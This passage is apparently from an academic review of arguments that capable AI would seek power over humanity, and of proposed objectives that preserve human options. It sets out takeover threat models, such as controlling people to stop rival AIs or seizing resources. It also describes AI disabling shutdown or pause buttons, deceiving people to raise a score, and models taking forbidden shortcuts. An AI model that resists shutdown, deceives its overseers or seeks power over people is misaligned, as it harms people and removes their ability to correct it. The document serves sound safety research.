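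In the full version of Carlsmith's fourth premise, the systems seek "power", while in the summary they seek "power over humans". He defines power as roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, which is power-to. A system that secretly took over a thousand computers would gain power in this sense without controlling any person. The fourth premise could therefore be true while people remained in charge of nearly everything, so the fifth has to connect the AI's gain with humanity's loss. Carlsmith does at least state the fifth premise separately, so a reader can reject it and accept the others.

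### Where "power" changes its meaning

The simplest version of the argument skips this premise. It holds that whenever one party gains power another loses it, that AI systems will gain power, and that people will therefore lose it. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that this argument uses "power" in two senses. If an AI gains illegitimate power over someone, that person loses power. But the reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power concern power-to, which one party can gain without anyone losing it, as with the painted rooms.

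Bales also distinguishes three kinds of loss. People might come under the control of AI systems that use illegitimate power over them, which he calls *domination* (though for Pettit the power needn't be used). They might lose the ability to build decent lives, which he calls *incapacitation*. Or they might lose their influence over the direction of civilisation, which he calls *disenfranchisement*. In a world run by AI systems, people who lived as comfortably as the hermit would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

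### Workers, obstacles and resources

There are three main ways to support the third step without changing the meaning of "power".

An AI might want control over people because their work is useful. For this to happen, it must be strong enough to make people obey but unable to do the work as cheaply itself. Forcing people to work must also serve its goals better than paying them. If the AI hired people instead, they might gain options, although they could also come to depend on it.

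An AI might instead seek power over people because they could get in its way, by shutting it down or building a competitor. This reason applies only if people can do the AI real harm and it expects them to try. Controlling them must also be less risky than bargaining with them or staying out of their way. Bales notes that people would fight back against an attack with whatever AI systems they still controlled. Even if control were the best choice, the AI might not need much of it. Governments already keep some dangerous technologies out of private hands, and an AI could do the same while leaving most of daily life alone.

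Both reasons depend on the AI's abilities falling within a certain range, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system can't control humanity, and a very strong one may have "little to gain from our labour and little to fear from our anger". Bales leaves open whether the zone exists, but if it does and AI improves gradually, some system will probably pass through it. The upper limit is probably higher for the reason based on fear than for the one based on labour, because an AI that could do all its own work might still worry that people would build another AI as strong as itself.

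The third reason is that people own or occupy things the AI could use. This reason applies even outside the Goldilocks zone, since an AI might take farmland from people who could neither help nor hurt it, but it depends on the AI's goal. Bales contrasts a system that must advise within the next minute on a single share trade with one that must make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. The first needs very little, while the second can always use more. Even so, the second will take what people have only if that is easier than getting the same things elsewhere, and only if it cares too little about people to refrain.

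If an AI took the farmland, people could starve without the AI ever giving them orders or controlling them, much as the hermit could shut out other miners by claiming every asteroid. So "power over humanity" is a misleading name for this danger, even though it might be the worst of the three.

Bales thinks the case for radical human disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems become vastly more capable than people and have goals without limits, but he considers the arguments for expecting such systems speculative.

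### Ranking options without knowing the goal

Tarsney examines the first two steps with very few assumptions. In his framework, an agent faces a decision tree, a diagram of its choices and the chance events that may follow them. Each plan gives the agent a *lottery*, a list of the probabilities of all the final outcomes. The more lotteries an agent can choose from, the more power it has.

The agent chooses whatever is best on average for its goal, and picks at random if two choices are equally good. We don't know the goal. Tarsney assumes only that the agent cares about something, that we can't rule out any pattern of preferences, and that we have no reason to expect the agent to favour one outcome over another.

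What follows depends on how one set of lotteries is larger than another:

- **It contains the other set.** Suppose one path leads to the garden, and another lets the agent choose between the garden and the library. An agent that prefers the library takes the second path, while one that prefers the garden tosses a coin. If both preferences are equally likely, the agent takes the second path three times out of four. Tarsney proves that agents are always more likely to choose the larger set in such cases. Survival is one example, since a living agent can usually get whatever would happen without it by doing nothing.
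- **It extends beyond the other set in every direction.** Suppose there are three places. On one path the agent reaches the place it chooses 60% of the time, and on the other 80%, with the remaining chance split evenly between the other two places. Any agent that cares where it goes will take the second path. Money, energy and computing power may help with nearly any goal in this way.
- **It would contain the other set if some outcomes swapped names.** A choice between the garden and the library is larger in this sense than the harbour alone. Agents are at least as likely to choose the larger set, and Tarsney proves that they are more likely to if, after the swap, it extends beyond the other in every direction.

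An agent may also take risks to gain power. In the second case, any agent that cares where it goes would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get onto the better path.

Most real choices don't fit these patterns, because each option closes off something that the other leaves open. In an example adapted from one of Tarsney's proofs, an agent starts in one of two rooms and can end up in any of four places. In the first room, it can rule out one place, and it then has an equal chance of reaching each of the other three. In the second, it can favour one place, which it reaches half the time, and it reaches each of the others one time in six.

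| | Room where it rules out one place | Room where it favours one place |
|---|---|---|
| Average result for an agent that dislikes one place and likes the others equally | 1 | 0.83 |
| Average result for an agent that likes only one place | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| POWER, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Empowerment | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first room because it offers protection from the one bad place. An agent that is hard to please prefers the second because it offers the best chance of reaching the one good place. The two rooms have the same POWER. Empowerment is twice as high in the first room, but this doesn't help predict what an agent that likes only one place will do.

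A better measure wouldn't solve the problem. Tarsney proves that there is no ranking of all possible situations that agents with unknown goals will always tend to follow. We would first have to know something about the agents' goals, for instance from how people trained them.

An AI deciding whether to take control of humanity could face a choice of this kind. Control might protect it from being shut down, but people left free might create things that it would want and wouldn't have thought of. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad discusses, likewise argues that disempowering people could reduce an AI's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with.

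### Absolute power

The difficulty mostly disappears for an agent that could gain *absolute power*, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent's goal, no situation is better than this, and coming close is nearly as good.

But the agent first has to gain absolute power. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to it, trying and failing is worth 0, and not trying is worth v. It does better to try only if its chance of success is greater than v. If v is 0.95, because ordinary life already gives the agent nearly everything it wants, it needs a chance above 95%. If v is 0.1, anything above 10% is enough. So the agent most likely to try is one that is hard to please and has a good chance of succeeding. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be much less informative about AI systems in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful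 people can't hope for absolute power. Seeking power in such a world is risky, and it can rule out other attractive things, such as a quiet private life.

One agent can have absolute power while others have power too. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but each would go along with any other topping somebody suggested. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the order, given how the others would behave.

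This no longer works if absolute power means being able to guarantee an outcome whatever others do. Two agents can't both guarantee incompatible outcomes. If an AI could guarantee any outcome, people couldn't guarantee anything it might want to prevent. The third step of the argument is then true by logic alone, without any assumption about scarce resources or hostile goals. But an AI can gain many options without coming close to this kind of power, and in those cases the step needs separate support.

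### How far an AI would go

Even an agent with a strong reason to seek power may have stronger reasons not to. Thorstad would find more money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He concludes that the argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than instrumental convergence. This claim, which he calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue something, such as power, so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

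Slightly wrong goals don't make an AI likely to seek power over humanity. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals, but nobody would need to fear it. The AI would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that it would disempower us to get it. Thorstad doubts that the usual examples show anything so extreme. In one, a simple agent earned rewards when it could see few dry tomato plants, and learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Language models understand much better what people mean. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why this would be wrong.

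That answer shows that the model could recognise an appalling plan when someone described it, but it is weak evidence about what an AI would do. A system working on a long task might never face the question so clearly. The models in the workplace experiment also sometimes took shortcuts that the rules plainly forbade. But taking a forbidden shortcut is very far from disempowering humanity, so these results don't support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit either.

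In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) complains that many mathematical models describe a "wise fool", an AI clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to see why it shouldn't. Bostrom would answer that an AI could see a reason without caring about it. His *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Thorstad accepts that a superintelligent AI might understand morality and not be moved by it, but he wants an argument that real systems will be like that.

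Thorstad makes a similar complaint about a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. In their example, an AI can destroy something in one region of the universe for the energy to make the same thing in another. If it gives our region a weight of 1 and another region a weight of 2, it strips ours to improve the other. Thorstad observes that the opposite weights would make it strip the other region for our benefit, and the model includes no reason for human designers to give their own region the lower weight. The best reply is that designers may not get the weights they intend. Also, an AI in the model could value our region a good deal and still strip it if it valued another region more.

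### Counting goals

Thorstad's most original objection is to Turner and colleagues' theorem that most goals favour avoiding shutdown because shutdown leaves an agent with only one option. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states that an agent can never leave. The agent can move freely among these states but does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour entering it.

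Anyone who accepts this result has a simple way to make AI systems harmless. But if a sensible AI would see all of Dreamland as much the same, then, as with the useless light switches, we can't infer what an AI will want from the number of available states, and so can't use that number to show that it will resist shutdown.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an AI's actual goals from what is true of "most goals". He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he came close to being one. If he could also commit blackmail or murder, there would be many more ways to rearrange his values that favour crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

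This is a convincing objection to predicting an AI's behaviour by counting possible goals, but defenders of the wider argument have other replies. Tarsney's result about money, energy and computing power doesn't depend on a count, since in his second case the extra power helps with every goal. Carlsmith's argument also doesn't require a "wide range" of agents to want catastrophic amounts of power. His fourth premise requires only some of the systems in use to seek power, and the damage may add up across many systems even if none of them was trying to disempower everyone. Tarsney says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

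However, the weaker premise makes it harder to believe that power-seeking systems would disempower all of humanity. If only a few systems seek power while the rest work for people, those few will face much more opposition.

### An AI that sees the world differently

So far, both sides have assumed that a capable AI would share our view of what is useful. *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025) questions this. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs some internal model of the world, and that model might be very different from a human one. If so, it isn't clear that the AGI would seek money, political influence or any other kind of power that people would recognise.

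Carlsmith's first premise limits this objection because it covers only systems that understand fairly accurately what power over people would bring them. People will probably build such systems if they want AI to run companies or plan military campaigns, and Carlsmith points out that training on vast amounts of internet text is a poor way to keep a system from learning about its position. An AI also doesn't need our concepts to compete with us. It might have no notion of property or government and still find that it calculates faster with more electricity.

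The paper acknowledges that the objection also gives people a new reason to worry, because an AGI might discover a kind of power that nobody has thought of. People guard banks, weapons and power stations because they know why someone would want them, but they would be slower to protect something whose use they had never noticed.

### An AI that leaves

Suppose an AI wants as many resources as it can get, is indifferent to people, and looks for those resources in space. This might seem the safest way for an AI to gain options, because nearly everything it could use is far from people.

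Before the AI can leave Earth, it needs rockets, fuel and computers, all of which people control. People can also still stop it, so this is when it has the strongest reason to control or deceive them. Bales suggests that this period might be temporary. Once the AI no longer needed people or faced a threat from them, it might leave them alone, especially if its goal was limited.

An AI that left Earth would have some reason to come back if its goal had no limit. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence without rivals could send out probes that build copies of themselves from whatever they find, so one successful launch would be enough to settle much of the observable universe. The probes would spread in all directions from Earth, and the AI could use nearby matter as well as distant matter. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whom Thorstad quotes, say that anyone who expects an indifferent AI to leave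 people alone must show that it would lose more than it gained by taking their resources. Thorstad agrees, but points out that this is about an AI that doesn't care about us at all. As the dispute over Earth's sunlight showed, a little concern could be enough to make an AI leave us alone if it had little use for what we need.

Stopping people from building a rival may be a stronger reason for the AI to seek power over them than taking Earth's resources. People who built one AI and lost control of it might well build another. Suppose the distant resources are worth 1,000,000 units to the first AI, and everything it could take from Earth is worth 1. If there is a 10% chance that people will build a second AI that takes 1% of the distant resources, the first AI expects to lose 1,000 units by leaving them free to build it. The size of the universe is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because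 having more resources elsewhere makes Earth's matter less by comparison but also gives a rival more to take.

A head start would reduce this danger to the AI. A rival that set out a century later at the same speed would reach each star a century after the first AI, and might find nothing left to take. The two might also want different things, or agree to divide what there was. But if the first AI still decided to prevent rivals, it couldn't do so from another star, since a signal from even the nearest one takes more than four years to reach Earth. It would have to leave something on Earth to watch the laboratories and chip factories. Even if people lost only the option of building very capable AI, they would live under a guard they couldn't remove, which is domination in Pettit's sense.

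The AI would have good reason to ignore humanity if its goal was limited, or if it was too far ahead for any rival to catch up and Earth wasn't worth taking. Bales adds that people might have weapons destructive enough to make attacking Earth not worthwhile. In one of his scenarios, people keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. People could still live well and govern themselves, but they would have no say in most of what happened in the galaxy. Bales isn't sure whether to call this disempowerment, because people could still do everything they can do today but would have lost almost all of the galaxy they might otherwise have settled.

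## AI objectives that protect people's options

Engineers could try to build an AI whose goal is to protect people's options, since people would be unwise to rely on an AI to leave them alone just because it preferred other planets. This applies instrumental convergence to people's goals rather than the AI's. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques argue in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) that if options help with almost any goal, an AI can help someone by giving her more of them, even if it doesn't know what she wants.

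### Limiting side effects

Earlier proposals tried only to limit the damage an AI does while it works on a task. *Relative reachability*, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises an AI for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if, for example, it had done nothing. A robot that smashes a vase receives the penalty because nobody can put the vase back together. *Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner and two colleagues proposed in 2020, penalises an AI for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. Gains count as well as losses, so the penalty also discourages the AI from acquiring power it doesn't need.

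Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham point out in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that both methods assess the world from the AI's perspective. Suppose a robot locks a woman in her study and keeps the key. The robot can still reach every situation because it can unlock the door at any time, and its own abilities have hardly changed. Both penalties could therefore be small even though she can't get out.

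### Helping people without knowing their goals

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, rewarded an assistant for raising a person's empowerment. In one simulation, four heavy blocks surrounded a person in the middle of a grid, and a robot could move the blocks but couldn't see where she wanted to go. One robot guessed her goal from her movements and treated every square as a possible goal. It succeeded in half of 100 trials. Sometimes it put a block on top of the goal, and she stood beside the block with no way to show the robot its mistake. A robot that raised her empowerment succeeded every time, though she took an average of 4.8 steps, compared with 2.3 in the guessing robot's successful trials.

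They also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of an AI copilot. The success rate was 17% with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that also received a reward for empowerment, which the program estimated roughly from how widely the craft's final positions varied. The second copilot learned to steady the craft. But when empowerment had too much weight in its reward, it overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can reach more positions than one on the ground.

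Franzmeyer and colleagues trained helpers to increase another agent's choice of future positions or moves. In a game of tag, pursuers caught the agent less often when its helpers tried to widen its choices than when the helpers shared its reward for not being caught. The researchers suggest this was because the score for widening choices changed at every step, while the agent's reward changed mainly when it was caught. In another game, the agent wanted an apple at the end of a narrow hallway. Some helpers that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because an agent in a hallway has few moves. Helpers that looked further ahead stayed out of the way.

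In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Vivek Myers and colleagues developed a way to estimate a person's empowerment, or influence on future situations, in more complex settings. Their mathematics supports a guarantee that a perfectly rational person with high empowerment can attain many goals if every outcome is a possible goal. Heitzig and Potham also prove this for simple choices. But Myers and colleagues warn that raising empowerment may work against a person whose goal would limit her ability to pursue other goals. Someone could also easily train an AI to reduce a person's empowerment by reversing the sign of the reward.

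Empowerment can also be high when a person can't get anything she wants, as with the useless switches. Suppose somebody rewires a lift so that each button reliably takes her to the wrong floor. Her empowerment doesn't change, because each button still leads to a different floor, but she won't reach the one she wants if she trusts the labels. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a related measure, how much a person's path reveals about her goal, has the same fault.

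### Measuring one person's power

Heitzig and Potham therefore measure how likely a person would be to attain each of many possible goals if she tried. The AI needs a model of how people behave when they have a given goal, but it doesn't try to find out which goal she actually has. Her power, in bits, is

I = log2 of the sum over all goals g of C(g)^ζ

where C(g) is her chance of attaining goal g, reduced if it would take a long time. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. If she can be sure of attaining whichever of two goals she chooses, her power is log2(1 + 1), or 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, each C is 1/2. The sum is then 4 × 1/4 = 1, and her power is 0.

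The behaviour model also includes people's mistakes. For example, a person choosing from a menu where each item meets a different goal might be 11 times as likely to pick the item she wants as any particular wrong one.

| Items on the menu | Chance of getting the item she wants | Power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 1.60 | 3.32 |
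| 100 | 0.10 | 0 | 6.64 |

The person choosing picks the wrong item from a menu of 100 so often that it gives her no more power than a menu of one. A menu of ten is best for her, but an AI that maximised empowerment would add as many items as it could.

### Sharing power between people

The power of a group is

P = −log2 of the sum over all people of 2^(−ξ × I)

where ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula penalises inequality. The penalty arises because each extra bit makes a smaller difference to the sum. With ξ = 1, someone with no bits adds 1 to the sum, someone with one bit adds 1/2, and someone with two bits adds 1/4. A smaller sum means a higher P.

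Take a user and a bystander who have 2 bits each. The sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so P is 1.

| User's power | Bystander's power | Total | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | −0.09 |

An assistant that added the two scores, as in Yang and colleagues' joint-objective test, would prefer the third row to the first, while one that maximised P would prefer the first.

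Heitzig and Potham penalise inequality because disempowerment is their main worry. They don't want an AI to make up for one person's helplessness by giving more power to people who already have plenty. They also draw on the idea that everyone has some minimal rights. If two people each have 1 bit of power, no gain for one can make up for the other losing it.

With ξ = 1, this protection works only against the gains of one other person. Suppose three people have 1 bit each. If the AI takes one person's last bit and raises the other two to 3 bits, P rises from −0.58 to −0.32, so the AI would do it. In general, a person's last bit is safe from the gains of up to 2^ξ − 1 others who start with 1 bit each, so a higher ξ gives more protection. Protecting it against everyone else on Earth would take a ξ of about 33, and the AI's objective would then depend almost entirely on the people with the least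 power.

The AI also has to consider the future. Its long-term score is

L = −log2 of the average of [the sum over future times t of γ^t × 2^(−η × P(t))]^ρ

P(t) is the group's power t steps from now, and γ makes later steps count for less. A positive η (eta) penalises changes in power over time, so having power of 1 at both of two steps scores higher than having 2 and then 0. The average is over the possible futures, and a positive ρ (rho) makes the AI prefer less uncertainty about them. The AI usually chooses actions with high scores, but not always the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham include this randomness because their measure almost certainly misses something about power, and an AI that pushed the score as high as possible might seriously damage whatever the measure missed.

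### Derived behaviour and tested behaviour

Heitzig and Potham derive several kinds of behaviour from small mathematical examples. In one, a person gives the AI an order but makes a mistake 10% of the time. Her chance of getting what she wants, reduced slightly for delay, is 0.89 if the AI obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks her once to confirm. Asking twice would take longer and give her more chances to make a mistake, so the AI asks once and then obeys. In another, the AI promises in advance how it will respond to a person's actions, because knowing this helps her plan.

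The result about switching the AI off is less reassuring. The AI usually leaves a pause button working, because a pause takes away its help only for a while, but it usually disables a button that would destroy it. Suppose people have 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without. If the AI expects them to press pause more than about one time in eleven, it disables the pause button too.

Other predictions, such as that the AI would follow helpful social norms, are hypotheses without a formal analysis.

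Only an earlier version of the measure has been tested. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) put a robot and one simulated person on a small grid with a locked door between the person and her goal. The robot wasn't given her goal, and every open square counted as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of her way.

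This shows the robot could learn several useful steps without a reward for her actual goal. But opening the door was an easy case, because it made many more squares reachable and harmed nobody. With only one person on the grid, the experiment couldn't test whether the robot would share power fairly. It also didn't include a pause button or anything the person might want to give up.

### When people want fewer options

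Some people want fewer options. A woman who enters a monastery may give away her property and promise never to leave. An AI that protects her options has a reason to stop her, much as the helper kept an agent out of the hallway where its apple was.

Heitzig and Potham reply that the AI would ask for confirmation but eventually obey, because refusing would also take an option away from her. But their formal example assumes an AI whose objective includes only her present power. If the objective also includes her future power, the AI has to weigh the option of entering the monastery against all the options she would lose afterwards. They expect it to make the same kind of trade-off with things people could use to harm themselves, and to provide those things only if the person would most probably not use them that way. It might therefore give her the option of entering if she only wanted to know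 that she could, but refuse if she had made up her mind to enter.

An AI meant to satisfy people's wishes might also try to change those wishes to ones that are easier to satisfy. The fair objective removes this incentive because it counts possible goals whether or not anyone has them. But people's power still depends on what they believe. If two people would both do better by cooperating, but each expects the other to cheat, the AI could raise the power of both by falsely assuring each that the other is honest. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for the gap between what people believe about one another and what the AI expects them to do. They also doubt that such manipulation is clearly undesirable, since the AI would do it only when it increased human power. This second reply is weak because it assumes the measure includes everything important about power, and Lukes's kind of power is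 easy to miss.

The list of possible goals is another weak point. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI could manipulate the list to improve its score. Heitzig and Potham describe a version that avoids choosing a list by treating every possible situation as a goal. But this version would count every pattern of useless switches, which is the same fault they found in empowerment.

### When the AI misjudges people or grows too powerful

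The score also depends on how well the AI understands people's abilities. Suppose it thinks the person with the menu is 101 times as likely to pick the right item as any particular wrong one, when the true figure is 11. It will offer her 100 items and credit her with 4.7 bits of power, although she has none. Heitzig and Potham recognise that an AI might form convenient but false beliefs about people, and they call for independent experts to try to break the approach. The randomness in the AI's choices may help a little, but it doesn't correct those beliefs.

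Records of what happened could reveal some of these errors. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose comparing how often people get what they are trying for with how often they would get it by chance, which would require recording what each person was trying to do. The researchers would use this comparison only to monitor the AI, not to reward it, because an AI with a reason to improve the figure would make it unreliable.

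The hardest objection is that an AI needs a lot of power to protect people's power. It may have to defend people from attackers and keep itself running. It may also gain power by accident, for example if it does research that people only partly understand. The formula for P includes only people's power, so it doesn't penalise a growing gap in power between them and the AI. Heitzig and Potham reply that it is debatable whether an AI's pursuit of power is a problem when people gain power too.

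This reply leaves out what would happen if the AI changed. A person's chance of attaining a goal depends on what the AI is likely to do, so her score can be high merely because the AI keeps helping her. The slave with the kindly master could also score well, because the score is based on expected outcomes rather than guaranteed ones.

As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan as though there were a small chance at each step that it would stop working or start trying to reduce human power. It would then have a reason to leave people with abilities that don't depend on it. They also suggest giving the AI a different task and allowing it to take only actions that it doesn't expect to reduce people's power in the long run. This would give it less reason to gather power for people's sake, though it would still have to measure their power correctly.

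### Limiting power within a team

Engineers can also penalise the harm one agent could do to another. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define one agent's power over another as the amount of reward the other would lose if the first acted against it for a single step. Each agent then maximises

task reward − λ × others' power over it

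where λ (lambda) sets the cost of being vulnerable. Suppose one way of working earns 3, but a partner could reduce this to 0, while another earns a guaranteed 2. The first is worth 3 − 3λ and the second 2, so the agent chooses safety if λ is above 1/3. Li and Dennis proved that in any finite game there is a set of strategies in which every agent makes the best trade-off it can, given what the others do.

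One test used a simulated kitchen with two cooks. Sharing the nearest pot saved time, but one cook could then spoil the other's soup by adding the wrong ingredient. With a penalty on power at every step, the cooks used separate pots. Their task reward fell by about 10%, from 104.9 to 94.4, while the power each had over the other fell by about 60%.

In a more dangerous version, mixing the wrong ingredients caused an explosion and a loss of 100,000 points. Cooks trained only on the task could each make the other lose more than 100,000 points on average. With the penalty, this fell to less than 140, again with about 10% less reward. A simpler method, which occasionally made one cook act against the other during training, failed to remove the danger. The chance of sabotage was so small that the cooks rarely saw any.

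An AI that protected people's options could have a similar penalty, based on how much people would lose if it turned against them. Like Pettit's account of domination, the penalty would apply even to power the AI never used. But Li and Dennis tested only small games in which the agents shared a goal, and their measure covers only one hostile step. An AI that could take one coin a day from someone would have little power over her by this measure, even if it could eventually take everything she had.
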